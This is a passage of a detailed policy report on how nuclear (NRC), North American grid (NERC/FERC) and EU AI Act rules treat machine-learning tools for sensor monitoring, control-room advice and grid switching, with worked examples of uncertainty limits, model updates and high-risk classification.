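The NRC dealt with some of these problems long before it began planning for AI. In 1998 EPRI asked it to accept on-line monitoring, in which a program estimates what each sensor should read while the plant is running, as in the coolant-loop example. Dennis cited the NRC's July 2000 decision on the request (ML003734509) as a precedent for modern AI. EPRI's *On-Line Monitoring Technical Specification Instruments* (2002) reprints the decision in full.

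Plants then had to calibrate every redundant safety-related sensor once per refuelling cycle. EPRI proposed calibrating at least one sensor in each group per cycle, in rotation, plus any that the program flagged. With four sensors in a group and two years between refuellings, a sensor could go eight years without a manual calibration.

The NRC's staff required the new method either to be at least as good as calibration, or to have an insignificant effect on safety and advantages that outweighed its faults. They found four faults:

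- the program checks a sensor only at the plant's present operating point, and not at the value where it must trip the reactor;
- it compares the sensor with an estimate, which is less accurate than a technician's test signal;
- nobody can trace the accuracy of that estimate to national measurement standards;
- technicians inspect the sensors less often.

EPRI answered with a study of about 6,700 calibrations from 18 plants. It found that sensors were as likely to drift up as down, and that redundant sensors did not tend to drift together. The staff accepted that the estimates were accurate enough. They also agreed that frequent monitoring gave more assurance overall during an operating cycle than one accurate calibration at each refuelling.

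They attached 14 requirements, and each plant had to address those that applied to it in its own licence amendment. The plant had to include the program's uncertainty in its limits, isolate the monitoring equipment from the safety channels, and apply nuclear quality assurance to the software. It also had to test all the program's features with known signals before first use and before each scheduled check.

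Another requirement excluded instruments that normally read near the top or bottom of their range, unless the licensee could justify including them. Auxiliary feedwater flow, for example, is zero in normal operation, so a sensor that has failed at zero looks healthy. Containment pressure sensors can have the same problem. Both instruments matter most during an accident, when it is too late to discover that one has failed.

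The scheme also had a form of fail-safe design. If a sensor's reading differed moderately from the estimate, the plant had to calibrate the sensor at the next refuelling. If the difference passed a higher limit, the plant had to immediately treat the channel as inoperable, even though the program might be wrong. The rotating calibrations limited the harm if the program missed a fault, especially one that affected the whole group.

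### How uncertainty narrows the limits

The NRC later commissioned a three-volume guide for its reviewers from the University of Tennessee, NRC's *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment*, also known as NUREG/CR-6895. The first volume, published in 2006, explains how to set the limit at which a channel becomes inoperable. In simplified form, the limit is

L = √(A² − E² − S²)

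where A is the drift and calibration error that the trip setting allows for, E is the uncertainty of the program's estimate, and S is a penalty for checking the sensor at only one point.

The pressure transmitter in the earlier calibration example has an allowance of 12 psi. With an assumed penalty of 2 psi, if the estimate is uncertain by 5 psi, the plant must declare the channel inoperable when the difference reaches 10.7 psi. If the estimate is uncertain by 10 psi, the limit falls to 6.3 psi. If it is uncertain by 12 psi, there is no usable limit, so the plant can't use the method. A less accurate model therefore costs the plant money through false alarms and extra calibrations, but it doesn't reduce the safety margin.

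The plant must also allow for drift between checks. If it runs the program every three months in an 18-month cycle, it can count only 15/18 of the sensor's normal drift allowance.

All this requires a good estimate of E. The Tennessee researchers calculated a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time, from three components: random noise in the sensor, variation in the model's estimates, and the model's systematic error. They tested ways of measuring the noise by using simulated sensors whose true noise they knew. One sensor had a noise variance of 0.174. A standard filter estimated it at 0.158, about 9% too low, while a tuned version estimated it at 0.172. For another sensor, the standard filter's estimate was about 15% too high. Underestimating the noise makes the model look more certain than it is, so a reviewer should ask the applicant for both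 the interval and the method used to measure the noise.

### Are the training data good enough?

The third volume of *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment* (Hines, Garvey and colleagues, 2008) reports seven case studies, most using data from real plants. Its model stores past sets of sensor readings. For each new set, the model averages the most similar stored sets to estimate what every sensor should read.

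The researchers deliberately corrupted the training data with stray values, a sensor stuck at one reading, and a sensor that slowly drifted. They then calculated how closely the sensors' readings moved together in each case. A stuck sensor no longer follows its neighbours, so engineers can use this calculation to look for one. A slowly drifting sensor still rises and falls with the others, so it is probably harder to find.

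Hines and colleagues also measured how noise affected a model of the water level in the pressuriser, the tank that controls pressure in the coolant system. The model could detect acceptably small faults only when the variation in the underlying signal was at least about three times the variation due to noise. A licensee could run the same test on its own data before relying on a model.

Faults are rare in well-run plants, so it is hard to prove that a program can detect them reliably. The NRC's first volume cites studies in which fewer than 5% of manually calibrated instruments needed any correction. At that rate, a thousand calibration records would contain fewer than 50 faults. Even if a program detected all of 50 faults, developers could conclude only that it misses no more than about 6% of faults, by the 3/n rule. Developers can add artificial faults, but they have to show that these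 resemble real ones.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

The model that averages stored readings also shows what can happen when conditions differ from the training data. Its estimate is

x̂ = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where each x is a stored set of readings and each weight w is larger the closer that set is to the present one. An average like this cannot fall outside the range of the stored values. Suppose the training data cover water levels from 40% to 60%, and the level rises to 70%. The estimate can be no higher than 60%, so the program finds an error of at least 10 percentage points in every level sensor and reports that sound sensors are faulty.

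The program can detect the problem by measuring the distance between the present readings and the nearest stored set. If the nearest set is usually within half a percentage point and is now 10 points away, the program should discard its estimate and tell the operator. Comparing all the sensors together also catches unfamiliar combinations that separate checks on each sensor would miss, such as a pump speed and a flow that are each normal but never occurred together in the training data.

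Someone has to set the maximum acceptable distance. A stricter limit rejects more estimates that the data do not support, but also more harmless changes, such as a new fuel load.

A check that rejects unfamiliar inputs suits monitoring better than protection. When a monitoring program rejects an input, the plant can go back to scheduled calibrations. But a protection system has to work during accidents, which are unfamiliar to any model trained only on normal operation. If the check switches the model off in an accident, the model provides no protection, so the developer has to train it on simulated accidents and justify relying on the simulator.

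### What the precedents are worth today

In 2000, NRC staff accepted the concept of on-line monitoring but did not review either of the two algorithms EPRI described. They left the choice to each plant, which would have to justify it. The later guide helps reviewers understand several methods, including neural networks, but the NRC stated that it endorsed none of them. *On-Line Monitoring for Calibration Extension* (Hines, 2009) also warned reviewers not to base decisions on its overview of the series alone.

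American plants were slow to use the decision. Hines and colleagues wrote in 2008 that they had only recently become ready to apply for amendments. Britain's Sizewell B plant moved sooner, gaining approval in 2003–4 and introducing the method in stages, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *The Sizewell B experience*. An expert interviewed by the magazine cautioned that the method was not a direct substitute for calibration. The NRC has since used its requirements for protection systems and its guidance on instrument settings to evaluate another proposal for on-line monitoring, from the company AMS.

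The confidence level in the 2000 decision also limits how widely that decision can apply. The staff wanted 95% confidence that a sensor's drift had at least a 95% probability of being within its allowance. In a simple pass-or-fail test, 59 successes in a row would meet that standard. Showing with the same confidence that the failure probability was no more than 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000. The staff's standard was reasonable because the plant had redundant sensors and kept calibrating some of them. It would be far too weak for a trained model that had to trip the reactor by itself.

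The decision is still a good model for an AI review. NRC staff compared the new method with the practice it would replace, listed the new method's faults, excluded the uses where those faults mattered most, and kept some of the old checks. They did this without having to understand every calculation inside the program.

### The Argonne and Sandia tabletop exercise

In a more recent exercise, the NRC and two national laboratories tried to work out what a reviewer should ask for. Vilim and colleagues write that the goals were to prepare and evaluate a mock submission for a safety application of AI, and to document the evaluation so that regulators and companies could learn from it. Argonne supplied the application, a condition monitoring system based on machine learning, and Sandia developed the framework for evaluating it.

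Its main published lesson is that applicants should be told the criteria in advance. It is unclear what error rate Sandia would have accepted, or whether the mock application would have passed a real review.

The NRC planned to publish the results as a Research Information Letter. In September 2025, Dennis said the letter would offer evaluation options for various uses. There is no sign that the NRC had issued it by late 2026. Until it does, the 14 requirements from 2000 are applicants' most detailed public example of what the agency might ask for.

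### Which uses can this evidence support?

The answer depends mainly on what protects the plant when the AI is wrong.

| Use | What a licensee could show now | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Extra warnings about equipment, with existing tests kept | The model finds some faults early, and a missed warning removes no protection | Supportable |
| Longer intervals between sensor calibrations | The model's uncertainty fits within the drift allowance, and technicians still calibrate some sensors | Supportable with a licence amendment |
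| Monitoring in place of scheduled pump or valve tests | Good detection of common faults, but few real examples of rare ones | Possible case by case |
| Control within fixed limits | The plant is safe under any correction that the limiter allows | Possible for suitable equipment |
| Sole protection against an accident | Many simulated successes, but doubts about the simulator and about unfamiliar events | Not supportable |

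Pump and valve monitoring is the AI use the NRC is most likely to have to judge next, because reactor developers want it and the agency is already working on a framework for machine learning. A licensee could follow the approach of 2000 by replacing only some of the tests at first. If a plant has four similar valves, technicians could test one in each cycle and compare the result with the model's prediction. These comparisons would give the licensee evidence from real valves, which no simulator can provide.

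If an AI system were a reactor's only protection, more computing power would not be enough to show that it was safe. A developer could simulate 30,000 accidents, but would still have to show that the simulator was right about events that have never happened. Engineers also use simulations to choose the trip settings for conventional protection systems. But they can see that a system set to trip when the water level falls to 17% will also work at 16% or 10%, whatever caused the fall. They have no such assurance about how a trained model will behave between tested cases, unless its developers can prove a rule about its behaviour across the whole range.

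## How does NERC treat AI in grid control rooms?

A nuclear plant sends its electricity to the grid and normally draws power from it to run its pumps after a shutdown. Operators in grid control rooms watch the flows on the lines and order changes when something fails. They work under standards written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit that covers the high-voltage system serving nearly 400 million people.

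Those standards were voluntary until after the blackout of August 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people. An alarm program in an Ohio control room had failed that afternoon, and the operators did not notice for more than an hour. In 2005 Congress provided for mandatory standards. Industry teams now draft them, the industry votes on them, and NERC submits them to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states. FERC can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to write one on a particular subject. Companies on NERC's register must follow approved standards, and fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day. In March, FERC (2026) approved eleven revised cybersecurity standards through this process.

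NERC and six regional bodies audit grid companies' compliance with reliability standards, but they do not approve control-room tools in advance. The grid has no counterpart to the 50.59 review, in which a nuclear licensee works out whether it needs permission for a change. A grid company can start using an AI tool and show its auditors later that it still met the standards.

### The 2024 white paper

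NERC published a nonbinding white paper in November 2024 that advises the industry on AI in real-time operations. It includes a survey, ways of dividing work between people and machines, a chapter on legal questions, and recommendations. According to the paper, AI is already in use in real-time operations, and the operator should have the final input on any action that AI generates.

"Final input" could mean an operator approves each action before it happens, which is close to Level 2 on the NRC's scale of autonomy. It could also mean the operator can overrule a system that is already acting. The difference matters because grid control rooms have long used automation that acts without an operator approving each step.

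The main example is automatic generation control, which keeps supply and demand in balance. Every few seconds a computer calculates how far its area is out of balance, a figure called the area control error. Leaving out a small correction for faulty meters, the formula is

ACE = (actual export − scheduled export) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

where B is a negative number that describes how strongly the area should respond to a change in frequency. Suppose an area should export 500 megawatts (MW) but exports 460, while the frequency is 59.98 hertz instead of 60 and B is −100 MW per tenth of a hertz. The first part is −40 and the second takes away another 20, so the area is 60 MW short. The computer then signals power plants to raise their output. The operator can suspend the system but does not approve each signal.

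A trained model could take over the last step, choosing which plants' output to change and by how much. The balancing standard, BAL-001, would apply to it as to any other controller. Among other things, BAL-001 forbids an area to stay beyond a set limit for more than 30 minutes in a row, whatever method the area uses to return within it. If "final input" meant that an operator had to approve every signal, the white paper would rule out AI in a job that conventional software already does unattended. Reading it as the power to overrule is more workable here, but that power protects the grid only if the operator notices a bad decision in time.

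### What the binding standards already require

In a 2026 notice, FERC described the cybersecurity standards as results-based, leaving each company to decide how to comply. The operations standards also leave companies room to decide this. They restrict AI without mentioning it, mainly by assigning certain duties to people and making companies responsible for certain results.

| Standard | What it requires | What it means for AI |
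|---|---|---|
| PER-003 | Certified operators fill the real-time positions | Software cannot fill the post |
| PER-005 | Companies train operators for their real-time tasks and verify that they can do them | A tool that changes a task can trigger a new check of the operator |
| TOP-001 | The transmission operator keeps its area reliable and assesses conditions at least every 30 minutes | The company answers for the result, whatever gave the advice |
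| TOP-010 | Companies have a procedure for the quality of real-time data and analysis | An AI tool used for the assessment needs quality criteria |
| CIP-004, CIP-005 and CIP-007 | Companies control access to important computer systems and protect them | AI tools and their suppliers may need restricted access |
| CIP-010 | Companies record how those systems are set up and authorise changes | A new model may or may not count as a change |

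A control room therefore needs certified operators however good its software is, but PER-003 does not specify how much of the thinking they must do. An operator who accepts every recommendation still satisfies it, just as a nuclear operator who stops checking advice still holds a licence. PER-005 helps a little by requiring the company to verify that its operators can do a real-time task after it changes. But the company has six months to do this, so operators may use a new tool for months before anyone tests them on it.

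NERC's rules may make it easier for AI to operate grid equipment directly than to order someone else to do so. NERC's glossary defines an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel to change or preserve the state of part of the grid. Power plants and local utilities must obey such a command unless doing so is unsafe, unlawful or physically impossible. On a plain reading, an AI program cannot issue one, so a nuclear plant would have no such duty to follow a program's request to reduce output until an operator adopted it. However, TOP-001 requires a company to maintain reliability through "its own actions" or through instructions, and if the company's software opens one of the company's circuit breakers, that is arguably the company's own action.

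TOP-010 comes closest to a requirement on accuracy. It requires the company to have criteria for judging the quality of the analysis behind its real-time assessments, to show that quality to the operator, and to act when the quality is poor. It does not set a maximum error rate or specify what data a model should have learned from. A company could comply with weak criteria, but an auditor can ask to see them.

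The nuclear industry has an extra safeguard in NUC-001. Under this standard, plants and grid companies agree on what the plant needs from the grid, such as a minimum voltage for its safety equipment. If the grid company loses the ability to assess whether it can meet those needs, it must tell the plant. This rule works when a program crashes, but the grid company won't know it has anything to report if a trained model keeps producing wrong voltages that look plausible.

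### When the cyber rules apply to an AI tool

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) cybersecurity standards apply to a computer only if its failure, degradation or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. Companies then sort their systems into high, medium and low impact, and the large control centres face the strictest controls.

A program that forecasts tomorrow's demand will usually fall outside the 15-minute test, because operators have hours to notice a mistake. A program that recommends which line to switch during an emergency probably falls inside it. Some tools fall between these cases because operators first use them for background information and later begin acting on their output immediately. A company has to reconsider a tool's classification when its staff change how they use it, even if the software stays the same.

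The access rules are also designed for human users. CIP-004 requires background checks and training before someone gets access to an important system. CIP-005 requires more than one proof of identity, such as a password and a code, for remote sessions started by a person. An AI agent that connects by itself is closer to what NERC calls system-to-system communication. The company must still control that traffic and be able to detect and cut off a vendor's connection. But it can't run a background check on the agent, and a second proof of identity adds little security if the program stores both proofs.

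### A vendor updates its model

Suppose a control room uses version 4.2 of a program that suggests how to relieve overloaded lines. The program reads its trained model from a separate data file. Every month the vendor retrains the model and sends a new file.

Under the current version of CIP-010, the company keeps a baseline for each high- or medium-impact system. The baseline lists the operating system, the installed software and its version, any custom software, the open network ports and the security patches. The company must authorise and document any change to these items. After the monthly update, the program is still version 4.2, with the same ports and patches. If the company treats the model as data, the baseline has not changed, and CIP-010 does not require anyone to authorise the update.

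Suppose a line with a limit of 1,000 MW is carrying 1,030 MW. Each megawatt of output that operators move from plant A to plant B reduces the flow on the line by half a megawatt, so they need to move 60 MW. The old model recommended moving that amount, but the new one recommends moving only 40 MW, which leaves the line overloaded at 1,010 MW.

A careful company could treat each model file as software and give it a version number, so that an update would count as a change from the baseline. CIP-010 would then require the company to verify that the change had not weakened its security controls and, at high-impact sites, to test for this beforehand. Neither check covers the quality of the model's advice. A new file could come from the right vendor, arrive intact, open no new ports and still give worse answers. *AI in the Control Room*, an article by the training company HSI, warns that the CIP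 standards were not written with self-learning or frequently updated AI in mind. It suggests that utilities ask who approves each model and how updates are tracked.

In this example the operations standards give better protection. The operator would see that the flow was still above the limit, and the company has to assess conditions at least every 30 minutes and act on any overload. But that safeguard depends on a separate calculation. If the vendor's model also did the assessment, one update could make both the advice and the check on it wrong. The simplest remedy is to keep the conventional calculation and rerun a fixed set of past overloads on each new model before operators see it. CIP-010 allows this but doesn't require it.

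A revised version, CIP-010-5, is due to take effect in Ontario on 1 July 2028, according to *Standards/Directories Enforcement Dates* (2026), a list by the province's grid operator, IESO. It is one of a set of revisions meant to let companies use virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share the same hardware, so AI was not the reason for the change.

### What NERC has done since

NERC reviewed its cyber standards in its *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (January 2026). The stated aim was to test the standards against new risks, and *CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026) lists AI among the examples. NERC staff started with 34 risks, asked the industry to rank them, received 88 responses, and kept 22 risks for a full assessment. Respondents ranked attacks on AI tools 18th, and NERC ranked them 21st in its final list.

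NERC gave these attacks 3.33 out of 5 for impact, the same as weak security at low-impact sites, which ranked 12th overall. But it gave them only 2.25 for likelihood, the second-lowest score on the list. The likelihood score depends partly on how often similar events have happened, and a risk with no known precedent gets the lowest mark on that criterion. This is a sensible way to decide what to fix first, but it pushes new technologies down the list until something goes wrong.

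In NERC's scenario for the AI risk, someone poisons the training data of an autonomous voltage system. The system then moves tap changers, devices that adjust a transformer's voltage in small steps, up and down until the grid becomes unstable and customers lose power. NERC matched each risk to the security improvements that would reduce it, out of 16 types. For attacks on AI, it chose only one type, specific plans for responding to an incident. It did not choose better control of configuration changes, though that might catch a poisoned model before it goes into service.

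NERC also defined the AI risk narrowly, as an attacker poisoning the training data. That definition excludes a model that gives bad advice because a new solar farm has changed the power flows, so the operations standards would need to address that problem. The roadmap recommends stronger proof of identity for remote access, encryption on public networks, and measures on basic security practice and cloud services, but none of its recommendations is specific to AI.

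NERC's work on cloud services could affect AI the most. Large models usually run in a supplier's data centre, where the supplier can replace a model without the grid company installing anything. NERC raised the priority of its cloud project, and Buchanan reports that by July 2026 the drafting team was meeting in person every month. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes the proposed "100-series" as a parallel, more flexible set of cyber standards for cloud and third-party systems. If these standards require suppliers to announce changes to hosted models, they will cover part of the update problem without mentioning AI.

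NERC's regional bodies have tried to explain AI to the companies they audit. In March 2026 Faruk Dziho of Texas RE, the regional body for most of Texas, gave a talk called *Artificial Intelligence*. Texas RE rates AI a moderate risk, partly because of the electricity it consumes. Dziho called AI a tool and "not a replacement for engineers or operators". He recommended human review, explainable models, secure access and good data, and said companies should fit AI into the existing NERC frameworks.

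Dziho also built two small models as illustrations. The first forecast hourly demand in Texas with an average error of 480 MW, on a system that peaks at 70,000 to 85,000 MW. That is a good result for a model that had no data on weather or holidays. The second searched a 180-point local network for points where the voltage was likely to be abnormal.

| | Model predicted normal | Model predicted risk |
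|---|---|---|
| Actually normal | 22 | 2 |
| Actually at risk | 5 | 16 |

The second model was right in 38 of 45 cases (84%), but it missed 5 of the 21 points at risk. With so few cases, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 92%, even if the points were independent. Dziho noted that the data came from a single snapshot of the network, with no equipment out of service. The test therefore left out the period just after a line fails, when operators most need warning. A company buying such a tool should ask how many problems it missed as well as how accurate it was overall.

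It is unclear whether NERC has started work on a standard for AI in operations. In its draft standards plan for 2027 to 2029, NERC (2026) expected most of the work to be on large computing loads, cloud technologies and AI. The AI work could cover control-room tools, AI's electricity use or both. Texas RE (2026) listed projects open for comment in August, including the cloud project, the draft plan and a change to incident reporting.

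NERC may also receive few reports of AI errors. RTO Insider's *CIP* (2026), a news page on grid security, reported that NERC received one report of a qualifying cyber incident in 2025. Those reports cover malicious acts. Companies must separately report a complete loss of monitoring or control at a control centre that lasts 30 minutes or more. They would not have to report an AI tool that keeps running but gives bad advice, unless it led to some other reportable event. The record of past incidents that NERC uses to rank risks may therefore include few such errors even if they become common.

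### How fast NERC can move

NERC has acted much faster on data centres' electricity use than on AI in control rooms. In July 2024 a large amount of data-centre demand suddenly left the grid, which can raise voltage and frequency. *NERC Large Load Actions* (Lauby, 2026) traces what followed to the end of 2025.

| Date | Data centres as loads | AI in control rooms |
|---|---|---|
| July to November 2024 | Incident, then a task force | White paper |
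| July 2025 | Incident review and white paper | Attacks on AI included in a risk survey |
| September to November 2025 | Level 2 alert and preliminary guideline | – |
| January 2026 | – | Cyber roadmap, with no recommendation specific to AI |
| May 2026 | Level 3 alert | – |
| July 2026 | FERC order | – |
| October 2026 | Final ballot on standards | – |
| November 2026 | Filing with FERC | – |

Level 3 is NERC's most serious alert. Under the plan NERC (2026) circulated in April, grid companies would have until 3 August to answer 29 multiple-choice questions and one open-ended question about what they had done. By September, PJM (2026), the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, had told its members that the standards project was formally open for comment. The accompanying definition of a "computational load site" explicitly names AI training and deployment. NERC's definitions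 therefore mention AI as something that uses power, but its rules for control rooms still do not mention it.

The filing came in November, about four months after FERC's July order and 28 months after the first incident. The white paper on AI in operations came out four months after that incident, and two years later it had led to no filing of its own. NERC can produce a standard within months when FERC orders one, so its procedures are evidently not the main obstacle.

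Data centres are easier to write standards for than AI, though. The incident showed up on the grid's instruments, and engineers can write a measurable requirement, such as staying connected when the voltage dips for a fraction of a second. Nobody has an equally simple measure of whether a trained model gives sound advice. No comparable AI failure in a control room has prompted an order from FERC. Standards that are filed quickly may still take a long time to enforce, because FERC has to approve them and companies need time to comply. For example, the cyber standards that FERC approved in March 2026 take effect in Ontario more than two years later.

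### Should AI act on the grid?

Supporters of AI in control rooms emphasize speed. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper by the grid operator for most of Texas, argues that machine learning can give operators real-time insights and recommendations that help them make faster, better-informed decisions at critical moments. ERCOT was describing AI that advises operators, but the same argument applies to AI that acts on its own. If a disturbance develops in seconds, an operator may not have time to read a recommendation and act on it. Grid companies already accept automatic action for this reason, for example when relays disconnect customers to stop the frequency from collapsing.

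Sceptics such as Dej Knuckey, a columnist for RTO Insider, argue that AI has to be reliable before people trust it with the grid. Dziho's remark that clean and abundant data are "almost never" available supports this view, since a model trained on poor records may fail in the rare conditions where fast action would help most. Errors can also spread between neighbouring grids because they are connected, and if several companies buy the same product, a faulty update could cause the same mistake in many control rooms on the same day. Operators cannot stop a grid while they work out what went wrong, as they could with a robot in a storage hall.

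The relays don't settle the question in favour of AI, because they act at fixed settings that engineers can test, which is also why the NRC accepts an automatic reactor trip. The case for AI is stronger in jobs where a simple device can limit the damage, as the nuclear regulators suggested for plant controllers. In NERC's scenario, if each step of a tap changer altered the voltage by 0.625% and a fixed rule allowed the AI two steps an hour, the AI could move that transformer's voltage by at most 1.25% in an hour, even if someone had poisoned its data. That would give the operator time to notice and take over. Engineers would still have to check the effect of many transformers changing voltage together.

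That approach does not work for opening a line or cutting off a city's supply. Each is a single large action, and limiting its size would not make a mistake harmless. For these actions, it is safer to interpret "final input" as approval beforehand. The exception is when the grid needs a response within seconds, which existing relays already provide in a form engineers can test.

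## How do European rules treat AI in grid operation?

In the European Union (EU), companies called transmission system operators (TSOs) run the high-voltage grid, usually one per country. National regulators oversee them, and the EU's Agency for the Cooperation of Energy Regulators (ACER) coordinates the regulators' work. The TSOs' association, ENTSO-E, helps draft technical rules for the grid. The European Commission, the EU's executive, adopts these as binding regulations, even though some have "guideline" in their titles.

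The main European rules on AI are in the AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, a general law that also covers AI in hiring, policing and border control. Electricity supply is only part of one entry in its list of high-risk uses. NERC's standards for the North American grid do not mention AI.

### The test for a high-risk system

That list is Annex III. Its second point covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A high-risk system is legal, but its provider (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) and its deployer (the company that uses it) both have duties. A TSO that builds its own tool and uses it is both provider and deployer.

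How European rules treat AI in grid operation depends largely on the definition of "safety component". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, changed that definition in July 2026. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them. A new paragraph excludes systems that companies use solely for non-safety matters such as optimising performance, efficiency or automation, but the next paragraph brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

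The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, interpret the term narrowly. To qualify, a system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure against risks that could injure people or damage property. Tools that only inform, support or optimise do not qualify, nor do tools used solely for cybersecurity.

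The draft adds a condition that is not in the wording of Annex III. A system counts as high-risk only if the company using it is a "critical entity", meaning its government has formally designated it under a separate EU directive on resilience. A national TSO would presumably be on its government's list, but a small local network might not be, so the same software could be high-risk at one but not the other. A vendor may not know which of its customers are listed, because customers don't have to disclose this. The Commission replies that the vendor can build to the high-risk standard anyway, or the customer can require it in the contract without explaining why.

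A system that meets the test may still be exempt from high-risk classification under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm and performs only a limited task, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for a person's assessment. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a 2026 briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, expects this exemption to be of little use to infrastructure companies, because a system that directly protects the grid does more than preparatory work. The Commission states that a provider cannot make a system low-risk simply by requiring human involvement, so adding a person to approve the output is not enough.

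The guidelines will not be binding, even in their final form. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation ran until 23 June, and the new definition became law a month later. It is unclear whether the Commission has since adopted the final guidelines.

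### First example: a load forecaster

A transmission system operator might use a trained model to predict the next day's demand and plan which power plants it will need. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples on its AI Act help desk, covers almost exactly this case. It lists a system that forecasts demand to optimise the grid as not high-risk, because something else handles the core safety functions.

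That answer depends on how the TSO uses the forecast. If the model predicts 60,000 MW and demand turns out to be 61,500 MW, a TSO with 3,000 MW of generation in reserve can cover the 1,500 MW error. But if the TSO has cut its reserve to 1,000 MW to save money after a year of good forecasts, the same error leaves it 500 MW short, and it may have to disconnect customers unless its neighbours can help.

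The forecasting software hasn't changed, and its stated purpose is still planning. But its failure could now endanger people who rely on electricity for heating or medical equipment, so the second half of the new definition might cover it. The draft guidelines suggest otherwise. They include the example of a system that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability, but excludes the system because it sees no direct link to harm. By that reasoning, the forecaster is also excluded, even with the smaller reserve. Risk grows in the same way when a nuclear plant calibrates its sensors less often because a model is monitoring them, but a nuclear licensee would have to review that change.

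A TSO could also use the forecaster for an explicitly protective purpose that the vendor never intended, such as deciding when to disconnect customers. The TSO would then become the provider and take on all the provider's duties. Under the omnibus, the original vendor must help by handing over documentation, describing known failures and giving access for tests. The vendor is exempt if it clearly specified that its product is not to be turned into a high-risk system, which gives vendors a reason to include that condition in every contract.

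### Second example: a switching tool

When a power line is overloaded, an AI tool may recommend opening a circuit breaker elsewhere to redirect the flow. An overloaded line heats up and sags, and it can start a fire or injure someone if it touches a tree. The tool appears to have a safety function if the vendor sells it to prevent this, but it looks more like optimisation if the vendor sells it to reduce the cost of congestion.

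The Commission's closest examples conflict:

- **High-risk:** a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions, such as grid stability or shutdown procedures.
- **Not high-risk:** a system that warns the control centre of a coming outage, so that an operator can switch loads to prevent it.
- **Not high-risk:** a system that detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check.

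The switching tool resembles all of these. The Commission excludes the outage warning system partly because it does not act by itself and only gives the operator more options. But the Commission also states, in the general part of the same draft, that human involvement does not affect whether a use falls within Annex III. If that is right, the operator's presence is a poor reason to exclude the warning system.

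Under the draft, providers should also consider whether a backup would prevent the harm. Many lines have relays that disconnect them before they are damaged, which would count in favour of leaving the switching tool out. This argument works for a single line but is weaker for the whole grid, because the power from a disconnected line moves to neighbouring lines and may overload them.

A version that operates the breakers itself is easier to classify. The Commission's list of safety functions includes controlling equipment to limit possible harm and triggering a safe stop. Even if the vendor advertises only lower costs, a wrong switching action could endanger people, so the second half of the definition would probably apply. The vendor could not avoid this by selling separate modules to choose the action and carry it out, because the Commission would assess them together.

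| Tool | Likely result | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts demand for planning | Not high-risk | Whether smaller reserves would change the answer |
| Recommends switching to reduce costs | Probably not high-risk | Whether bad advice could endanger people |
| Recommends switching to prevent damage | Arguable | Which of the Commission's examples it resembles most |
| Carries out switching itself | Probably high-risk | How much the relays count as a backup |

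### AI inside a nuclear plant

According to the draft guidelines, a trained model that controlled a reactor's feedwater would not be high-risk under this part of the Act. The Commission relies on the resilience directive, which leaves the specifically nuclear parts of a power plant to the treaties and EU laws on nuclear power. However, AI used as a safety component in the equipment that sends the plant's electricity to the grid could be high-risk, so a model that protected the plant's main transformer might be subject to duties under the Act.

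The Act's high-risk rules for infrastructure add nothing to the oversight of the cooling, where a failure could do the most harm, but national nuclear regulators already oversee it. Other parts of the Act still apply to the company. For example, it must take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who work with any AI system, including a document assistant.

### What the duties are

If the switching tool is high-risk, Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for the system, and Article 26 sets duties for the TSO that uses it.

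| Article | Requirement | For the switching tool |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Manage risks throughout the system's life | Work out what happens if it opens the wrong line |
| 10 | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data | Include storms and equipment failures as well as ordinary days |
| 11 | Keep technical documentation | Describe the design and the tests before sale |
| 12 | Record events automatically | Log each recommendation or action |
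| 13 | Give the deployer clear instructions | State the known limits and the expected accuracy |
| 14 | Make human oversight possible | Let an operator understand, overrule and stop it |
| 15 | Be accurate, robust and secure | Resist faulty inputs and poisoned training data |
| 26 | Use the system properly and monitor it | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers and keep the logs |

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare, but none of these articles sets a maximum error rate. A TSO could therefore compare two vendors' declared figures but would have to decide for itself whether either was good enough.

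Human oversight has the most effect on a control room. Under the article reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it while it is in use. So far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
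- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state.

Under the Act, an operator must be able to overrule the system but does not have to approve each action in advance. This is one of the two things that NERC's white paper could mean by "final input". The Act goes further than NERC's standards by naming automation bias, and Article 26 requires the TSO to choose overseers with the competence, training, authority and support for the job. Authority matters because an operator who expects blame for ignoring the machine is unlikely to overrule it often. The Act does not prescribe a test of how many wrong recommendations the overseers catch.

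Stopping "in a safe state" also takes some planning on a grid. If the switching tool only gives advice, the operator can turn it off and carry on with the usual procedures. But if the tool is carrying out five switching steps and the operator stops it after the third, the grid may be less secure than it was before the first step or would be after the fifth. The provider would have to check every intermediate state, or build the tool so that it could undo the steps it had completed.

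### Who checks the system

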